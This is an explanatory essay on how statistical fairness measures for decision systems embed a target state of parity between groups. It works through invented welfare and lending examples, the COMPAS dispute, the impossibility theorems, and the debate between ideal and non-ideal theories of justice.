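# Revising the Target State in Statistical Fairness Measures

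## What a target state is and how fairness measures come to contain one

A statistical fairness measure is a number that an analyst computes from a system's decisions to compare how groups of people fare. Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use such measures to check the software that helps them decide who gets a loan, bail, an interview or a benefit. Every measure relies on an idea of how the results would look if the system were fair. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, call this a target state, a term from political philosophy. In most fairness measures the target state is parity, a gap of zero between groups on some chosen quantity. Choosing the quantity is a value judgement, so people who agree on every figure can still disagree about which quantity to use.

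Suppose a city welfare office uses a model to choose which applications to investigate. A flagged applicant has to hand over bank statements, may get a home visit, and waits longer for the money. Some applicants live in the north of the city and some in the south. What would the model's results look like if they were fair to both groups?

For each applicant the model supplies a prediction: it flags the application as likely to contain a serious error, or lets it through. The actual outcome is whether the application did contain one. (For applications that the model lets through, the office learns this only if it investigates a sample of them anyway.) The base rate is the share of a group whose applications contain a serious error. Crossing prediction with outcome gives four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. Here are the cells for an invented office with 1,000 applicants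 from each side of the city:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, serious error | 240 | 60 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, no serious error | 60 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN): let through, serious error | 160 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): let through, no serious error | 540 | 810 |

The base rate is 40% in the north and 10% in the south.

*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes three choices that turn these cells into a fairness measure: which groups to compare, which people within each group to count, and what should be equal among them. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, counts everyone and holds when the model flags the same share of each group. False positive rates are equal when, among people whose applications were in order, the model wrongly flags the same share in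 north and south. True positive rates are equal when, among people whose applications contained a serious error, the model catches the same share in each group.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, combines the last two conditions. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = north) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = south) for both y = 0 and y = 1, where D = 1 means a flag, Y is the actual outcome and A is the group. Predictive parity holds when the same share of flagged applicants in each group turn out to have a serious error. Equal false positive share holds when wrongly flagged people make up the same proportion of everyone in each group.

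| Measure | Quantity compared | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / whole group | 30% | 15% |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Equal true positive rates | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 40% |
| Equal false positive share | FP / whole group | 6% | 9% |

So the office could truthfully say that its model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It would also be true for a northern applicant to reply that the model flags northerners twice as often as southerners, and for a southern applicant to reply that southerners are more likely to be investigated for nothing.

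The denominators are easy to get wrong, even in reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which is the false discovery rate. *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (Sahlgren 2024) labels the formula for equal true positive rates "predictive parity". Comparing two published figures therefore requires checking the denominator of each.

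### The two jobs of a target

A target state serves as both a yardstick and a goal. Fazelpour and Lipton find both functions in how philosophers use the idea of a perfectly just society, and Sahlgren finds them in fairness measures.

Measuring unfairness requires first choosing a target state. The model flags 30% of northern applicants and 15% of southern applicants. To call this difference unfair, the office must also assume that the two shares should be equal. The amount of unfairness is then 15 percentage points. If the office instead uses equalized odds as the target, it finds no unfairness in the same decisions.

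The target becomes a goal when someone sets out to close the gap. Engineers can rebalance the data from which the model learns, constrain the learning itself, or adjust the score at which someone is flagged. In each case they look for the best-performing model that meets the chosen parity, so the choice of parity determines whose treatment changes. Suppose the welfare office adopts demographic parity and keeps its total of 450 investigations. It must then flag 225 people in the north, 75 fewer than now, and 225 in the south, 75 more than now. But only 40 of the southerners not now flagged have a serious error. At least 35 of the new flags must therefore go to people without one, and the number of wrongly flagged southerners rises from 90 to 125 or more. An office that had adopted equal false positive share would have counted that as a step backwards.

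### Why zero is a moral claim

Statistics can establish how large a gap is and how sure we can be of it, but not that the gap ought to be zero. Chouldechova (2017) writes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Hertweck and Heitz likewise hold that the choice among measures needs a moral justification rather than a technical one.

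The gap can be zero when something is still wrong, because parity compares groups and so misses wrongs that do not depend on comparison. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. Denial rates are the same for all groups, yet each defendant has a grievance about how the judge should have treated them.

Closing a gap can also harm people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that demographic parity assumes a positive decision is good for whoever receives it, and gives a medical treatment with possible side effects as a counterexample. Equal treatment rates would mean treating more minority patients and fewer majority patients than is best for them, which can leave both groups worse off. In the welfare office, the "positive" decision is itself a burden, so the office could reach equality by investigating more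 people in the group it now investigates less. Someone who thinks fairness is about relative standing may accept that, but someone who cares about how badly off people are will not.

The cells also don't record the size of the harm. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that statistical criteria leave open, among other things, whose errors matter and how harm grows with a mistake. An applicant who has to answer one extra phone call and an applicant who misses the rent each count as one false positive. For this reason, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) assesses how decisions affect people's welfare instead of assessing predictions, and it allows for the same wrong decision harming members of one group more than members of another.

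A moral claim usually gets into a formula in steps, and the later steps are easy to overlook. A designer begins with a broad ideal, for instance that group membership should make no difference. That ideal can be expressed as statistical independence between group and decision, or as the absence of a causal effect of group on decision, and Fazelpour and Lipton note that the two versions can lead to different verdicts on the same case. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends writing down the steps from concept to conception to metric. Its worked example applies John Rawls's theory of distributive justice to a bank, and can arrive at a measure whose target is the best attainable financial position for the marginalised group. That target does not require zero difference between groups, which suggests that the field uses parity more out of habit than because fairness requires it.

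### From selection tests to COMPAS

Researchers had this argument once before, after the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in employment and in federally funded education. The tests that employers and colleges used immediately came under public scrutiny, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased against a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary's target was zero systematic error for each group when a single line, fitted to all students, predicts college grades from test scores. In data from three colleges, Cleary found little evidence that the SAT, a college admission test, failed this standard for Black students.

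Critics objected that when base rates differ, a test can pass Cleary's standard and still produce quite different false positive and false negative rates. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed another target, that the number of people selected divided by the number who would succeed should be the same in each group. In the welfare office example, the equivalent ratio is flags to serious errors, which is 0.75 in the north and 1.5 in the south, so this measure would show a large gap against the south. Thorndike also shifted the question from whether a test is fair to whether its use is fair, since a college can apply different cut-offs to the same scores. Within two years Nancy Cole had proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn had described what is now called predictive parity, without endorsing it.

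In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described the equivalent of equalized odds, along with several competing definitions. They concluded that group parity was not a workable basis for selection because it could end up approving the discrimination it was meant to correct, and they proposed openly weighing the social value of outcomes instead. Research on quantitative definitions then largely stopped. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the competing definitions had left no clear way to tell when one was preferable to another. Linn had identified the difficulty in 1976: "Values are implicit in the models." With the question still unsettled, the federal employment service began in 1981, without public debate, to rank test-takers only against others in their own ethnic group. Congress banned the method in 1991.

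The dispute came back in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, accused a risk score called COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. The company Northpointe had built COMPAS to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide on release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. A flag here means a medium or high score, and the actual outcome is a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same thing as a new offence. All the measures defined above follow from those counts:

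| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Flagged people who were rearrested | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive share | 21.8% | 14.2% |

ProPublica's journalists stressed that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe replied that the score met predictive parity, meaning that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Some critics thought the journalists had set the cut-off for a flag too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance in error rates remained at a much higher cut-off. Chouldechova also proved that when base rates differ between groups, a score that meets predictive parity cannot equalise both the false positive and false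 negative rates.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year file had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table, and the shares of flagged people who were rearrested, are therefore too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change after correction, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

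*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, says both sides were right about their own numbers. The numbers measured different things. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) blames part of the rancour on a failure to make clear how each side was assessing fairness. That is probably true, but clarity would not have ended the dispute. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble and a judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone have reason to want different targets, even after reading each other's definitions.

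### What it means to revise a target

An office that finds a gap can retrain its model or move its thresholds and then measure again in the same way. This changes the numbers in the confusion matrix but keeps the target, which is the condition that counts as fair. Revising the target means changing that condition. The office might compare different groups, count different people within them, choose another quantity, or replace the target of a zero gap with something else, such as a ceiling on the gap. The size of the gap can then change even though every applicant has received the same decision as before.

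Suppose the welfare office has adopted equal false positive rates, and southern applicants complain that it needlessly investigates too many of them. The false positive rate is 10% in both the north and the south, so the office's measure shows no disparity for retraining to fix. But the office wrongly flags 90 of every thousand applicants in the south and 60 of every thousand in the north. To measure that difference, it would have to divide by everyone in the group instead of only the people whose applications were in order. It is not obvious that the office should make this change. A defender of the old target would say that the south has more wrongly flagged people because more of its applications are in order, and that each of those applicants runs the same risk as their counterparts in the north. The southerners could answer that the total number of needless investigations is what affects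 a neighbourhood.

An organization can also revise its target to make a problem disappear from the measure, so a better score under the new target is not a reason to adopt it. If the office had started from demographic parity, switching to equalized odds would have removed a gap of 15 points, but the same northern applicants would still have been investigated. Fazelpour and Lipton, who themselves want ideals to stay open to revision, warn that companies can choose a parity measure and present it as proof of fairness. They cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone.

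## Finding the value judgements inside a measure

To judge a claim like Pymetrics's, one has to work out what the company counted as fair. The formula gives part of the answer, and the way people apply it gives the rest. Five questions bring out both, starting with the three choices that Hertweck and Heitz describe:

1. Which quantity should be equal?
2. Between which groups?
3. Among whom: everyone in each group, or only people with a certain outcome?
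4. Whose record of the outcome does the calculation use?
5. How large a gap is acceptable?

Suppose a lender wants to screen loan applications with a model and tests it on past borrowers, 1,000 men and 1,000 women. According to the lender's records, 200 of the men and 400 of the women fell behind on payments, so the base rates are 20% and 40%. In both groups, the model flags 75% of those who fell behind and 25% of those who kept up. Once the lender starts using the model, it will refuse every applicant the model flags.

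| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind, flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Kept up, flagged | 200 | 150 |
| Fell behind, not flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Kept up, not flagged | 600 | 450 |

These decisions meet one of the following targets and miss the other three:

| Target | Men | Women | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds: true positive rate / false positive rate | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | Yes |
| Demographic parity: share flagged | 35% | 45% | No |
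| Predictive parity: flagged people who fell behind | 43% | 67% | No |
| Equal false positive share | 20% | 15% | No |

As in the welfare office, the choice of quantity decides who has a complaint. Women have one under demographic parity, and men have one under predictive parity and equal false positive share. One way to choose is to look for the quantity that corresponds to what happens to people. Chouldechova does this for a simple sentencing policy, in which high-risk defendants get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the difference between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If the rates differ by 20 percentage points and the sentences by 10 months, the group with the higher rate gets sentences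 two months longer on average. The calculation applies only where being classed as high-risk brings a penalty. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there a false positive may be a benefit.

Even the target that the lender meets depends on comparing all men with all women. Suppose that 150 of the 600 women who kept up with their payments are single mothers, and that the model flags 90 of them (60%) but only 60 of the other 450 (13%). Overall, it flags 25% of the 600 women, the same rate as for men. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes how broad categories can hide unfairness to people who belong to several groups at once. Testing every combination of characteristics does not fully solve this problem, because the number of combinations grows quickly and the smallest groups produce patterns that are due to chance.

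The lender could also compare men and women who earn the same salary. If women's lower pay explains all of their extra flags, the 10-point gap disappears. Whether that clears the lender depends on why the women earn less and whether salary is a proper ground for refusing a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that equalized odds makes the same kind of comparison, but holds the recorded outcome constant instead of salary. They call the choice of what to hold constant a "key normative question", since it can hide past inequality.

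The files may also be inaccurate. Binns mentions that clerks may have been more lenient with men's repayment deadlines. If they recorded only half of the men who fell behind, the true number is 400, and 200 of those men appear in the files as reliable. If the model flags these 200 at the same 25% rate as other men with clean files, it catches 50 of them, plus 150 of the 200 who were recorded. Its true positive rate is then 50% for men and 75% for women. The lender had met only one target, equal true positive rates, and now misses it, although the model's decisions are the same.

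Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the outcome. Public bodies therefore often fall back on it when they have no reliable record of outcomes, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) explain in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also prescribes it as the check for profiling that selects people for closer investigation. But demographic parity can miss large differences in error rates between groups. In the paper's worked example, a bank shortlists 30% of mortgage applicants among both younger and more experienced workers. Among applicants who would not repay on time, it wrongly shortlists 26% of the younger group and 10% of the experienced one.

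Finally, few institutions insist on a gap of exactly zero. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 United States guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. The lender accepts 65% of men and 55% of women, a ratio of 0.85, so it would pass. But if the analyst divides the refusal rates, 35% by 45%, the ratio is 0.78 and the lender fails. European courts do not expect perfect parity either. According to Wachter and colleagues, they also consider how badly a decision can hurt each person and how many people it affects, which no fixed ratio measures.

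### What the impossibility theorems prove

The lender did not miss three targets through carelessness. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. People who fall behind make up a share p of the group, and the model flags TPR of them. The others make up 1 − p, and the model flags FPR of them. It follows that:

- share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR
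- false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR
- predictive value = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Men and women have the same TPR and FPR, so only the base rate p differs, and it appears in all three lines. The gap in the share flagged is the difference in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR, which is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model flags reliable and unreliable borrowers at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Bargh and colleagues prove this result in general for demographic parity and equalized odds.

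The formula for predictive value leads to the conflict in the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova rearranges it as

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where PPV is the predictive value and FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 − TPR. Suppose the lender wants a flag on a man to be as reliable as a flag on a woman, at 67%, while still catching 75% of the men who fall behind. The formula then fixes the men's false positive rate at 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75, which is about 9%. A man who would have kept up would face a 9% chance of refusal and an equally reliable woman a 25% chance. The same conflict arises whenever base rates differ, which is how Chouldechova's theorem follows from the formula. The only exceptions are degenerate ones, such as a model whose flags are never wrong.

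In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem about three conditions that apply to scores before anyone sets a cut-off. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

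If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals that group's base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0.

Neither theorem depends on how the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a loan officer or a judge does not remove the conflict. The theorems concern only particular sets of equalities, and many other combinations remain possible. For example, the lender's model has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates despite very different base rates. The theorems also do not rank the targets, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation on how to settle conflicts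 between them.

The impossibility results also matter less once someone accepts a gap between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting all three conditions approximately requires a situation close to one of the two exceptions, perfect prediction or equal base rates, and the smaller the permitted gap, the closer it must be. But the gaps people might accept still leave some choice of error rates. In the COMPAS data, keeping predictive value at exactly 59% for Black defendants while lowering their false positive rate to that of white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova finds that letting predictive value differ by even a few points allows a wide range of other error rates.

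Above all, the theorems take the base rates as given. They don't address whether the data are accurate, or whether the difference in base rates between groups is just or permanent. Chouldechova questions the accuracy of the COMPAS data, noting that police in the United States cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people whom the data count as law-abiding may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

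### Beliefs about the world behind each target

Two people can therefore accept every theorem and still choose different targets because they explain the base rates differently. In 2016 Sorelle Friedler and two fellow computer scientists named the main options. One is "what you see is what you get", the belief that the data reflect people's real qualities about equally well for each group. The opposing belief is that measurement distorts the differences between groups. It often goes with an assumption the computer scientists called "we're all equal", which holds that the groups are essentially alike in their underlying qualities. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so a designer has to assume something about them.

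Hertweck and colleagues object that "equal underneath" can mean two things. People are born with some potential, they turn it into actual abilities, and institutions then measure those abilities. Groups may have equal abilities that institutions measure inaccurately, which is measurement bias. Or they may have been born with equal potential but developed unequal abilities, which Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias. In the lender's case, it would be measurement bias if clerks excused men's late payments. If women miss more payments because more of them raise children alone, the files are accurate and the difference comes from life's bias.

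These explanations call for different corrections even when both seem to favour demographic parity. If the clerks hid half of the men's late payments, the lender has been refusing too few men, and it would move towards refusing 45% of both groups. If the files are accurate but the difference is unjust, it might lower the refusal rate for women to 35% and lend to 100 more women. If those 100 were picked at random from the 450 flagged women, about 67 would fall behind, which could leave them with debts and a worse credit record. Weerts's online teaching chapter *Philosophy* gives a medical version of the problem. If doctors overlook more cases of a disease in one of two equally affected groups, equal rates of diagnosis would be fair, but no one knows which of the undiagnosed patients are ill.

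People disagree about when life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequality is unjust if it comes from circumstances people are not responsible for. Rawls's theory allows unequal talents to lead to unequal rewards under certain conditions, including that social class at birth plays no part and that the arrangement does the most for the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. If the habit is more common in some cultures and gives their children an advantage, a luck egalitarian may call the resulting gap unjust, while others see nothing wrong with it.

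From this, Hertweck and colleagues build the most plausible general rule they can, which is that demographic parity is the right target if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has produced a difference between them. They then reject the rule, using counterexamples to argue that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. On their argument, agreeing about which past differences were unjust does not settle whether decisions should be equal now. This is a useful check on the common argument that parity must be the remedy because a group has suffered injustice. The injustice is a reason to consider parity, but parity's effects on the people concerned also matter.

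Binns starts from the explanation and looks for measures that fit it. If a college believes differences in test scores come from personal choices, it can require equal calibration, which lets admission rates differ as much as graduation rates do. If it believes they come from unjust structures, it can require demographic parity. It can also add points to the scores of disadvantaged applicants and then treat people with the same adjusted score alike. Binns concludes that the contrast between group and individual fairness is mostly a disagreement about explanations. An applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower raw score has to argue that the adjustment was wrong, because the principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't specify which cases are alike.

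Wachter and colleagues offer a quicker test, which needs no theory of justice. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every recorded outcome correctly would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model could fail it. A perfect version of the lender's model would refuse 200 men and 400 women. Because it makes no mistakes, it would meet equalized odds, predictive parity and equal false positive share. But it would miss demographic parity by 20 points, twice the gap of the imperfect model. The lender could therefore meet three of the four targets, including two it now misses, while refusing women at twice the rate of men indefinitely.

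The test also helps with a disagreement in the literature. Binns treats equal false positive rates as a response to structural bias, while Wachter and colleagues class equalized odds as bias preserving. Both are partly right. Equalising error rates can change decisions a great deal compared with an unconstrained model, but anyone who adopts that target accepts the recorded outcome as the standard for a correct decision. Equalized odds is therefore the wrong starting point for a lender that distrusts its own records.

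Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures because they read European Union law as aiming at substantive equality, which takes account of the lasting effects of past disadvantage. They acknowledge that this recommendation rests on a value judgement, since a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality has no reason to object to preserving it.

### The case for keeping the population's rates

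Poe and El Mestari (2023) sharply criticise this line of thought in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that if women in the population really do fall behind twice as often as men, a model trained on a representative sample will correctly reflect that. Statisticians use "bias" to mean a departure from the true value, but many fairness researchers use it to mean a departure from equality between groups, so they end up calling a true value biased. Poe and El Mestari argue that this mixes description with morality and commits the is-ought fallacy, the mistake of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone.

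They also criticize the idea of hidden qualities. They argue that if nobody can observe a group's real creditworthiness, nobody can know that the records distort it, and that a lender may care about default itself. They also find the correction absurd in practice, because the wider the gap between groups, the further a lender must depart from its data to close it, until a quota would do the same job without machine learning. To illustrate this departure, they ran standard correction methods on three synthetic datasets. The most thorough method cut their measure of group difference from over 2,300 to below 5 and left data that no longer resembled the original. This result mostly confirms that the method does what its designers intended, and it cannot show whether the original data deserved to be preserved.

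Part of the criticism is right. An unjust rate can still be accurate, and a lender that reports 20% for women because 40% seems unfair will mislead its own staff and perhaps its borrowers. But the is-ought fallacy applies to the other side as well. The fact that 40% of women fell behind does not imply that a lender ought to refuse 40% of women, or any other share. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that loans should go only to people who are likely to repay on time. This premise is a value judgement, though it may well be a good one. The lender also had to decide what counts as falling behind, and a limit of one week could give different base rates from a limit of three months.

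Leaving a model unconstrained is also a choice. As Weerts notes, models trained without any fairness constraint are often calibrated about equally well for each group. A lender that adds no constraint will therefore tend to get equal calibration, a target with its own defenders and critics. Poe and El Mestari write that the trade-off they describe does not mean that outcomes should not be equitable. Their argument supports stating the lender's estimate of the rates separately from its decision about how to treat people in light of them, but it gives no reason to prefer the existing rates as a target.

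### Images of "a doctor"

The lender has an outcome to predict, even if its files are poor, but a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written requests, does not. If someone asks for "a doctor", a picture of a woman is no more correct than a picture of a man, so there are no false positives to count, and equalized odds and predictive parity have no meaning. The developer can only assess the mix of people across many pictures, and it must specify the mix it wants before it can call the actual mix skewed.

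In an invented country with three ethnic groups, A, B and C, a developer generates many pictures of "a doctor" and compares them with three possible targets. The last column gives the share of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group to match the target (half the sum of the differences).

| | A | B | C | Pictures to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's pictures | 85% | 10% | 5% | |
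| Share of the country's doctors | 60% | 35% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of the population | 70% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 52% |

Workforce shares suit someone who wants pictures to show medicine as it is. This target preserves the existing distribution under Wachter and colleagues' test, but that does not make it the worst one for minorities. Group B supplies more than a third of the doctors and would appear less often under population shares. Someone who prefers population shares might argue that any child should be equally likely to see a doctor from their own group, or that each group's share of doctors would match its share of the population if all groups had had the same chances. Equal shares make small groups as visible as large ones, but they depend heavily on how the developer draws the categories. Splitting group C in two, for example, would raise its combined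 share from a third to a half.

When the only groups are men and women, the choice between equal shares and population shares often matters less, because the two are nearly the same. The more important choice is whether to use the actual shares of men and women in the profession as the target. For nurses or building workers, this can change the target by tens of percentage points.

The other reading questions apply here too. Somebody has to sort the pictures into groups, and because the people in them do not exist, the only record is how a labeller perceives each face. The request names no country, so the developer must decide whose workforce or population to use. The measure also needs a tolerance, because the figures vary by chance. A model with a 10% chance of drawing a member of group C in each picture will often produce anywhere from 4 to 16 of them in a batch of 100.

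The "among whom" question becomes which requests the target covers. A general request for a picture leaves the developer free to choose a mix, but a picture of a surgeon in a Paris hospital in 1900 can be historically inaccurate. A developer that applied equal shares to both kinds of request would misrepresent the past to meet a target meant for general requests.

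## Should the target be a fixed standard or a working hypothesis?

Whichever target a lender or developer chooses, some of the people affected will say it is wrong. If the target states what fairness requires, their complaints may show that the system falls short of it, but they cannot count as evidence against the target itself. If the target is a working hypothesis, meaning a proposed solution to a known problem, a complaint that the problem persists is evidence for changing the target.

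Political philosophers have long argued about the same choice for whole societies. Ideal theorists first describe a fully just society, then judge actual societies by how far they fall short of it. Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustices and complaints, and ask what causes them and who should act.

### The case for a fixed ideal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put ideal theory first. Ideal theory works out the principles for a society in which nearly everyone follows them and in which poverty or other hardship does not make them unworkable. Non-ideal theory deals with questions such as how to punish people, resist unjust laws or compensate for past wrongs. Rawls thought the ideal offered "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". Without it, a reformer can list problems but cannot tell which are the most serious, or whether fixing one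 will make another worse.

Rawls's ideal is fixed in the sense that it does not change when people ignore it or when existing institutions make it hard to reach. But Rawls expected philosophers to revise it by going back and forth between general principles and firm judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. For example, a theory of justice that could not accommodate the judgement that slavery is unjust would have to be rejected.

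John Simmons defends Rawls's ordering in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He compares justice to height in a mountain range, where a climber who always walks uphill may end up on a minor summit and have to descend before reaching the highest one. Suppose the welfare office could reduce needless investigations by buying records of what applicants spend. Its figures would improve every year. But if a just benefits system would not monitor poor people's spending at all, the office would have to abandon this method to reach one, and a long contract with the data supplier would make that expensive.

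Lowering a target to what designers can achieve now could also excuse injustice, because present injustice would then help set the standard by which they judge it. A lender whose loan officers will not give up a prejudice against women might settle for a gap of 10 points, which would from then on count as fair. Sahlgren mentions this danger as a reason why some theorists assume that everyone complies with the principles, since that assumption keeps concessions to the status quo out of the principles themselves. The danger is especially serious for fairness measures because the organization that decides what is achievable is often the one being assessed.

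### The case against a perfect standard

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, rejects this ordering in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argues that people choosing among real options do not need a description of perfect justice, and that having one would not be enough. They can compare two options without knowing the best possible one, just as they can find out which of two mountains is higher without having heard of Everest. In a passage quoted by the French review site La Vie des idées, Sen finds "something deeply odd" in the belief that every comparison requires "a prior identification of a supreme alternative". A review in Outlook India likens ideal theory to consulting the Mona Lisa to choose between a Van Gogh and a Dalí.

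A perfect standard is not enough to compare imperfect options, because they can fall short of it in different ways. The lender's current model has equal false positive rates for men and women, but a 24-point gap in how often its flags are correct. The alternative worked out earlier has flags that are correct equally often for men and women, but it has a 16-point gap in false positive rates. An ideal in which both gaps are zero does not determine which model is closer to it.

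A defender of ideal theory can reply that a proper ideal would include weights for the two gaps. But the lender could then apply those weights directly to the two models, without comparing either to the perfect model. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on an academic group blog, argues that weighing principles itself requires ideal theory. That seems too strong. Weighing does require principles, but we can find them by thinking about actual cases as well as by thinking about a perfect society.

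The post's other example, whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later generations can live in a more just society, is harder for Sen. Nobody can answer that question without some idea of what the later generations would gain. This is Simmons's point again, and the comparison with Everest does not answer it, because a climber can know which of two peaks is higher without knowing which of them leads to a higher one.

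The trouble with Simmons's mountain picture is that nobody knows how all the possible arrangements compare, and new technology and political events change which would be best. Karl Popper objected in 1945 that if we expect to change our aim along the way, the steps we have already taken may lead away from the new one. His objection counts against any target that takes decades to reach, even one its supporters call provisional. It gives an organization with a fairness measure a reason to prefer targets it can test soon and steps it can reverse.

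Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, made a different criticism in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He argued that ideals can hide oppression. Theorists who begin by imagining equals cooperating on fair terms have little use for concepts like racial domination. Their theories then leave out what Mills calls "actual historic oppression and its legacy in the present", which suits those who benefit from that legacy. Fairness measures can leave out the same history, especially those that Wachter and colleagues call bias preserving.

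Mills's criticism may not count against ideals as such. Sahlgren reads the key passages as an attack on the false picture of society that theorists start from, which leaves room for ideals about how things ought to be. A detailed description of a society without sexism can also help people notice features of their own society they take for granted. The criticism applies most clearly to targets that people adopt without asking how the present differences between groups arose.

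### Ideals as hypotheses

Elizabeth Anderson keeps ideals but treats them as hypotheses. *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), her book on racial segregation in the United States, draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who thought that people begin to examine their values when their habits run into trouble. On this view, inquiry starts with a complaint. People then find out what causes the problem, and after that who can change those causes and who ought to. An ideal is a hypothesis about what would solve the problem, and people revise it if it does not. Fazelpour and Lipton contrast this with "extra-empirical" ideals, which people use to judge practice but never test against experience.

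One of Anderson's examples is the ideal of a race-blind society. Someone who uses it as a fixed standard may conclude that colleges should stop considering race immediately, because considering it departs from the ideal. Someone who treats it as a hypothesis will ask what would happen if colleges stopped, in a country that has treated people differently by race for centuries. That person could still support race-blindness as a long-term goal while deciding that it is a bad admissions policy.

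The test is hard to apply because complaints may stop when people are afraid, have given up, or do not know how a system treated them, and may continue when the system has done nothing wrong. Fazelpour and Lipton therefore refer to reasonable complaints, but deciding which complaints are reasonable takes moral judgement. Critics of Anderson's own remedy, racial integration, argue that it puts heavy burdens on Black people and may not be desirable even if it is achievable. Under Anderson's method, these complaints are evidence about the ideal of integration, so its supporters cannot dismiss them as a failure to live up to it.

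### Fairness measures as small-scale ideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most technical research on fairness is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers take an ideal from court cases, people's intuitions or, less often, philosophers such as Rawls, turn it into a parity measure, and try to close the gap. They consider changing only the model, and do not ask how the gap arose, how the model will affect people once it is in use, or whether somebody else ought to act. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that fairness measures share three failures with ideal theories of whole societies.

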